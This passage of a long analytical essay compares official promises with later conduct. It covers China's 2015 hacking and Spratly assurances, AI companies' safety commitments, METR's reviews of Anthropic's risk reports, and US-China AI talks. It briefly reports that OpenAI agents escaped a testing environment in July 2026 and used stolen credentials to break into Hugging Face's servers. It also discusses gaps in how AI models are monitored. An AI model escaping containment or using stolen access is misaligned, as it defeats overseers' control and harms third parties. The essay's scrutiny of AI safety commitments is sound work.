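Some of the fall may also be due to better concealment. The army's hackers were careless, and some had checked their personal Facebook accounts on the same equipment they used for attacks. The ministry's hackers were more skilled and sometimes worked through contractors. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may already have planned to move espionage from the army to the ministry, and that Xi's promise won it diplomatic credit for the change. In that case, they write, Beijing had always meant to continue commercial espionage but "to stop getting caught".

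FireEye's evidence does not support the idea that hacking groups were under a general order to hide their activity. It saw no coordinated change in tactics, and one group that attacked chemical companies kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. But this evidence covers only groups FireEye could still detect, and FireEye might have mistaken a group that had learned to hide for one that had stopped.

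These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different things about how long the restraint would last. If China held back to avoid sanctions, it would have less reason to do so once relations had soured, as they had by the 2018 trade war. Army reform could keep soldiers out of commercial theft for good without restraining the ministry. The evidence fits a real and lasting reduction in the army's commercial hacking better than a decision by the whole Chinese state to stop.

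### Guns and missiles on the reefs

China had said before September 2015 that the islands would have a military use. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said that the construction would meet "the need of necessary military defense" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2015*). She also said that it did "not impact or target any country", almost the same words that Xi used five months later. By then China was already building a 10,000-foot runway on Fiery Cross Reef, according to *On the Defensive*, an article by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project that studies satellite images.

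Three weeks after Xi's visit, Hua confirmed that the islands would have a limited number of military facilities "for defense purposes only". When a reporter asked how this fitted with not militarising them, she replied, "I wonder how you understand the word 'militarize'" (The Diplomat, *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea*, 2015). She blamed the United States and its allies for militarising the area with patrols and exercises.

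Some early accusations that Xi had broken his assurance were mistaken. In February 2016 China placed long-range anti-aircraft missiles on Woody Island, but Xi had spoken only of the Spratlys, and Woody Island is in the Paracels, a different group. The White House then urged him to extend his statement to the whole South China Sea, according to Rappler's *US presses Xi on South China Sea non-militarization*.

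In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative published images of weapons in the Spratlys. They showed guns about 20 feet long, most likely anti-aircraft guns, on China's four smaller outposts, next to smaller objects that were probably short-range defences against cruise missiles. On the three larger islands, China had built platforms of matching size and covered what it had installed on some of them.

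The Diplomat's *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016) defends China against the charge of breaking its word. It argues that "does not intend" is weaker than "will not", and that China had exempted necessary defences both before and after Xi spoke. It also argues that the guns could hit only aircraft flying almost directly overhead, so they did not "impact or target" anyone, though weapons such as long-range anti-ship missiles and fighter squadrons easily could.

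China later deployed such weapons. The US State Department accused Xi of breaking his promise and said China had put anti-ship cruise missiles on the islands (The Washington Times, 2020). In March 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Associated Press that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands, with anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, jamming equipment and fighter jets. The argument used to excuse the guns in 2016 therefore no longer supported Xi's claim about other countries.

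It is less certain that Xi was lying in 2015. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, said in 2019 that China had "walked away from that commitment", citing its 10,000-foot runways and missile deployments. But China was openly building runways before Xi spoke, so the runways don't show that it later changed course. The missiles might show a change, or Xi may have planned them from the start. China's naval commander, Wu Shengli, said the amount of defences would depend entirely on "the level of threat we face", according to RUSI's *Defining Militarisation*. Beijing could therefore say that Xi had been truthful about his intentions and that American patrols had changed them.

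### What an observer could have predicted that day

| Known by 25 September 2015 | Hacking | Spratly Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Joint text saying that neither government "will" steal secrets, with gaps over knowledge and purpose | One side's statement of what it "does not intend", with the main word undefined |
| Penalty | Sanctions that Washington had threatened and could still impose | None announced |
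| Checking | Investigators would have to identify the hackers, their sponsor and their purpose | Commercial satellites could photograph the reefs |
| Work under way | Detected break-ins had already fallen by about six-sevenths | Runways under construction and military facilities announced |

In both cases, the best guide to what China would do was what it was already doing. Someone who looked up Xi's phrase about not targeting any country would have found Hua's statement from April, and could have predicted military facilities on the Spratlys with confidence. Predicting long-range missiles would have been harder. Hacking break-ins were already falling, and although FireEye had not yet published its counts, a company with similar data could have seen the decline.

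The threat of sanctions was a reason to expect some restraint in hacking that Americans could trace to the Chinese state, but less of a reason to expect it in thefts that the ministry could hide or blame on a contractor.

China's conduct on the islands was much easier to check than its hacking, yet that did not restrain it. In 2016 everyone could see guns in photographs of the reefs, but Beijing did not accept that guns counted as militarisation, so the photographs could not settle whether Xi had broken his word. By contrast, when Kennedy promised in 1962 to remove the missiles from Turkey, both governments knew what removal would look like.

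Tests of China's sincerity on hacking were also hard to interpret. Just after the summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* proposed watching whether China investigated thefts and made arrests. *The Washington Post* reported that China had arrested some hackers before the visit. But the Council's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* noted that the American government had not confirmed this, and that security experts with contacts among Chinese hackers thought the men had supplied software to the army rather than worked for it. The arrests could have been the start of a real crackdown or a token gesture before the summit.

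Xi could have said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" whether it planned to install missiles or only a few guns, so the statement gave almost no evidence on the question that mattered most to Washington. American officials could have learned more by asking Xi's staff whether anti-ship missiles or fighter jets on the Spratlys would count as militarisation. If the staff had clearly said yes, China could not have denied that its later deployments broke the assurance. If they had refused to answer, American officials would have had a reason to expect those deployments.

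## What AI companies promised about safety and what they did

An AI company's safety work is harder to observe than a missile on a reef, which a satellite can photograph, because most of the work happens on the company's own computers. Governments, customers and competing firms therefore depend heavily on what the company tells them. Since 2023 the largest developers have made safety promises to governments, investors and the public, and some are now old enough to compare with what the companies did.

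### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

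The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means trying to make them do harm, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They said they would reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

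Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on its wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53.3% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
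| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Cover every listed type of risk in red-teaming | 2 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The next lowest score was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92.2% for identifying AI-generated content, overstates what companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and earned most of those points automatically.

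A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. The scores may therefore understate what the companies did, but they may also overstate it, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

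The scores also cannot show what the promises changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies might have done this anyway because it advertises their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. An observer could have used the date of signing to predict which companies would disclose more, but could not have concluded that signing caused the difference. Similarly, Chinese hacking of companies was already falling when Xi promised to restrain it.

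The wording also allowed companies to do very little. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models stayed below that level had almost no obligations. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Six AI companies signed another voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The outside audits could supply some of the checking that the 2023 commitments lacked, if the public can see the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,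 Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it so.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that would be harder to keep. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. A few more companies signed later.

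Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, and by late 2025 twelve companies had. Some were late, including Elon Musk's xAI, which had only a draft ready by the deadline and published its finished framework in August 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or said what capabilities would make them pause development.

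The missing pause thresholds matter most, because the companies promised in Seoul to stop under certain conditions. If a company never states those conditions, no one can show that it broke the promise. Xi's statement about "militarization" had the same defect. But Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, and a firm with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

### Computing power for alignment

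In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" over four years. This official pledge seemed unusually specific. Computing power is the scarcest resource in AI research, so a company that did not care about safety would have found the pledge hard to keep.

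The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "this effort" in an announcement about a new team. It also made the pledge much easier to meet, because many kinds of work can count as safety.

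The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. And because the pledge ran for four years without yearly targets, OpenAI could have used almost none of the promised computing power by May 2024 and still have planned to keep the pledge. An outside observer would have needed the company's internal accounts to know whether it still planned to do so.

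### Testing before release in Britain

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in June 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had committed to giving his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, he announced an agreement between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to do much of this work.

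Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March without first giving the institute access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's Nick Clegg said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

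These replies suggest that Sunak announced more than some companies thought they had agreed to. The description of the promise was his, and early access "for research" need not mean access before a launch. Anyone relying on a government's account of a company's promise should therefore look for the company's own words.

Companies later did more to keep the promise. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. An observer who concluded in April 2024 that the companies would not keep the promise would have proved too pessimistic by the summer, at least about Anthropic.

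### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, presenting it as the more cautious developer. People who spoke with its leaders in the early years, including an early investor, say the leaders gave private assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, or at least not with a product launch. These accounts spread after March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most common tests. The accounts are recollections, and no document recording such a promise has become public.

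Anthropic's public language in 2023 was similar but weaker. In an essay on its safety views, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This policy did not limit what the company built or sold.

Anthropic told investors something different, according to a fundraising document that TechCrunch described in April 2023. The company planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, and it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Both messages could have been sincere, since a firm might build a powerful model and delay its release. But investors were funding a specific plan, and that plan was the better guide to what Anthropic did.

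In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly defended being at the frontier after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, published a list of actions that he thought contradicted the company's stated concern. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and that this works far better "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly, but also said the basic strategy had been Anthropic's for many years. If so, the people who remembered a promise to hold back may have mistaken a tactic for a principle.

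Amodei also listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, such as supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and blocking uses of its models that could help someone make biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. He also mentions its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. This is probably weaker evidence of Anthropic's safety intentions than the limits on biology, because the company could also justify it as commercial and political caution.

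### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their safety frameworks that a competitor's conduct may change their own. Under OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

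Anthropic adopted a similar clause in October 2024. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the existing risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

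| Date | Company | Framework or revision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Would pause training or delay release if safeguards were not ready; allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Would release only models whose remaining risk was "medium" or lower |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added the clause about competitors |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced its four risk levels with two; added the clause about competitors |
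| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the insider threats its next security standard had to stop, days before first applying it |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons |

A clause of this kind makes a promise weaker but more honest, because a company that would abandon its safeguards under competition anyway tells observers so in advance. Observers then have to predict what the least careful competitor will do, as well as what the company itself will do. Suppose a company has five competitors, and each has a 10% chance every year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 41% within one year and 65% within two. A sincere company would therefore probably be free to relax its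 safeguards within two years, without any change in its own values.

Companies also have to judge each other with poor information. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories had disclosed nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. A firm would often have little evidence of whether a competitor's safeguards were comparable to its own, and might weaken its own in response to a competitor's lapse that had not happened. Its competitors could then cite that decision as a reason to weaken theirs. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts before relaxing its safeguards reduces this risk, if the company can get those facts.

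Anthropic went further in early 2026, when it dropped the promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Calvin criticized this change, made in version 3 of the policy, and a second, weaker framework that he said put no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

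About seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside each company, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the second and third needed other people to agree.

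A sincere person in Amodei's position could believe that slowing down was urgent and still not do it alone. He argued that coordination would allow more time for safety research without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. So even a completely candid interview with him about the dangers of AI would not have revealed whether Anthropic would delay its next model.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Their responses gave little evidence about their companies' plans, because supporting a joint slowdown commits nobody until there is an agreement. Karpf objects that the industry should not be policing itself, and points out that Anthropic, the company calling for restraint, was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A slower race benefits the leader more than its pursuers, but the leader also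 gives up the most if an agreement holds back its best model. Anthropic's position therefore does not settle whether the proposal was self-serving.

### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has provided the most useful evidence of how a company's public statements compare with what it knows privately. In 2026 it reviewed parts of two risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

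The first, from February 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and the risk that AI might automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were being used. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

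A second report followed in August, and METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

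The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read the whole public report carefully and believed it would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. The review's criticism is easier to trust than praise would be under the same terms, because a company has little reason to let unfair criticism through. But readers who know only that a company can veto reviews cannot tell whether it has blocked less favorable ones.

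METR also described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the report, under terms that predated Anthropic's promise in September to let evaluators work inside the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the promised access as permanent. It will take years to establish whether the access lasts, but outsiders can check part of the promise sooner, because evaluators can say whether they have been let in.

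METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But the review found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger.

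Anthropic also expressed more certainty about the speed-up in the public version of its August report than in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

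The public sentence may have been true, since the estimate of 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the uncertainty, and the true figure could have been above or below two. On both monitoring and research speed, the private version was more worrying than the public one. Two examples from one company cannot show that this is typical, and Anthropic is unusual in having let outsiders compare the versions. Competitors that publish less may have larger gaps between their private and public versions that nobody has measured.

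METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. A company might make such redactions out of caution, to protect a commercial lead, or to hide bad news. METR was allowed to say that important evidence was missing and to describe it in general terms, which made it less likely, though still possible, that Anthropic was hiding bad news.

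### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also investigated an incident at OpenAI, at the company's request. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups disputing the reasons. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety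 concerns or speaking out" but gave no more detail.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

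These accounts differ more on motive than on events. All three researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information while sincerely trying to make an outside investigation work. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more harshly because the work embarrassed it. Someone who had seen the messages to METR and knew how OpenAI had treated similar breaches could judge between these possibilities. Neither side has published that evidence, and each benefits if its own version is believed.

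The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff less candid whichever account is right. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three researchers warn that the company's communications about the case had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They no longer worked at the company when they wrote this and were in a dispute with it. Still, employees who are unsure what is allowed can become more careful even if they don't think a dismissal was unjust.

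If employees are afraid to speak about safety problems, an outsider can learn less from their silence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a company is equally likely to have a serious hidden problem or not. To use invented figures, if employees who knew of a problem would mention it 60% of the time, hearing nothing raises the evaluator's confidence that there is no problem from 50% to about 71%. If fear cuts that 60% to 20%, hearing nothing raises the evaluator's confidence only to about 56%. Employees could give the same honest, cautious answers in both cases, but the evaluator would learn much less from what they left out in the second.

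OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared or how it differed from permitted contact with METR. Employees who know no more than the public cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest way to avoid the same fate is to have fewer of them. Reports of trouble would then become rarer but more convincing, since an employee who expected to lose their job for making one would need a strong reason to do so. The employees most likely to stop talking are those unsure whether what they have seen is serious, and an evaluator would want to hear from them early.

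## Chinese and American official statements on AI safety, 2023–2026

The last of Amodei's steps towards slowing AI development was an agreement with authoritarian governments, in practice mainly China's. Whether such an agreement is possible depends on what Beijing and Washington intend. Most of the public evidence about their intentions consists of speeches and meeting readouts, and the 2026 readouts do not always match.

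### What Chinese officials have said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July 2026 it published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo on China's willingness to cooperate. The memo has twelve entries, seven about the Chinese government and five about Chinese experts and China's AI safety institute.

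In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called for international cooperation on AI risks. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Six months later, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI.

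MIRI's evidence is all public. It includes no private assurances and nothing on China's binding rules, spending, chip controls or military use of AI. MIRI was also looking for promising signals, and China's government talks about AI so often that MIRI would probably have found some even if Beijing had no plans to limit anything. It would be more informative to know what share of Chinese officials' statements on AI mention the dangers, whether that share is rising, and what officials say when they argue for faster development.

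Most of the statements are also too general for China to clearly violate. Several call for rules made through the United Nations, where agreement could take many years, and none specifies a kind of model that China would delay or give up. The most specific is Xi Jinping's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Xi on "loss of control"

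In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists about the speech. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed out that Chinese policy has long demanded "controllability", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" probably refers instead to AI systems behaving in ways nobody wanted. Xi had used the phrase in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, but he is not known to have applied it to AI in particular until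 July.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it only perfunctorily, but Xi gave a prominent place to the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI. Arcesati thinks the word "inherent" might reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves, but she is not convinced that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal ran an essay that treated human control much more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

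The January remark is arguably better evidence than the July one because Xi was speaking to the party leadership at a study session, while in Shanghai he was also addressing countries that China wanted to recruit to a new AI organisation based there. In the 1930s, Vansittart learned more from what Germans told other Germans than from what they told foreigners. But the party chooses what to publish about its study sessions, so even the January remark reached outsiders with official approval.

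Lu connects the change to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the most general ones as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the best in the world, Beijing has more reason both to fear them and to look responsible to foreign customers, and either motive could have produced the same speech.

Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies could publish. Outsiders can check that prediction. Yet Xi also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

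### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. China's delegation came from several ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America. Americans who wanted to discuss how models fail therefore faced a team led by an expert on the United States. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

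The choice of delegates was weak evidence of what each side wanted from the meeting. A government that wants to compare testing methods has to send people who know them, but China's Foreign Ministry would normally lead a first meeting with a rival on any subject. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. MIRI summarizes it as Xi agreeing that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. The statement is narrower than that, because it doesn't cover AI that detects an attack or advises the person deciding.

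Neither side gave up much by making the statement. The United States had already said the same about its own forces in 2022, and there is no public sign that China had planned to let a machine decide. Satellite images also cannot show what software a command bunker runs. The statement may matter more inside China, where an officer who proposed automating the decision would now have to contradict Xi.

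### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the readouts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks.

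Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held those talks in Manhattan on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Responsibility for the AI talks had thus moved from the technology specialists and diplomats who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

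Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet as Berkowitz (2026) describes it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording comes from state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and its Chinese list of eight points of consensus.

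| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI, about risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
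| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The lists agree on everything except the name. The White House said China had accepted Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua never used it in describing the same agreement. The omission looks deliberate, because Beijing accepted other American wording. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had based the new relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and Xinhua's September list includes both words and adds "respect".

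The name could matter in practice because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at almost everything, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. An official deciding whether a malfunctioning chatbot was an "SI incident" would reach a different answer depending on which meaning they used. The disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about readouts, since one government announced an agreement that the other's words did not support, even though anyone could check the point within a day.

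### The incident channel

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". According to Bessent, each side should be able to use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

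The threshold matters in cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. If the channel had existed, Washington might have had to warn Beijing, or it might have treated the break-in as a matter between two American firms. Neither government has published anything that would settle whether a warning was required.

A government risks almost nothing by agreeing to a channel, so the agreement is weak evidence of either side's intentions. It would risk more by using the channel, because reporting an accident would reveal what its systems can do and how it lost control of them, and the rival might use or publicise that information. In 1979 the Soviet government hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk even from its own doctors. The first warning that embarrasses its sender will therefore be much better evidence of intentions than the agreement to set up the channel.

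Silence on a channel will be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious has happened, that a government is hiding something, or that a company has not told its government about an incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Regular test messages and minor reports would also show each side what the other considers worth mentioning.

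### November in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi were due to meet again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

By early December neither government appeared to have announced holding the promised round of talks. Officials may count the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen as the November exchange. They may also have met without saying so, or missed the date. A short delay would reveal little about either side's intentions, but if the two sides never compare testing methods, the most useful part of the September agreement will not have been carried out.

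On 20 November, Bessent instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a second version, which requires human involvement only before a "major military operation". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second would do so only if an attack by one drone counted as a major operation. Even the first requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean approving each strike or switching on the system a week earlier.

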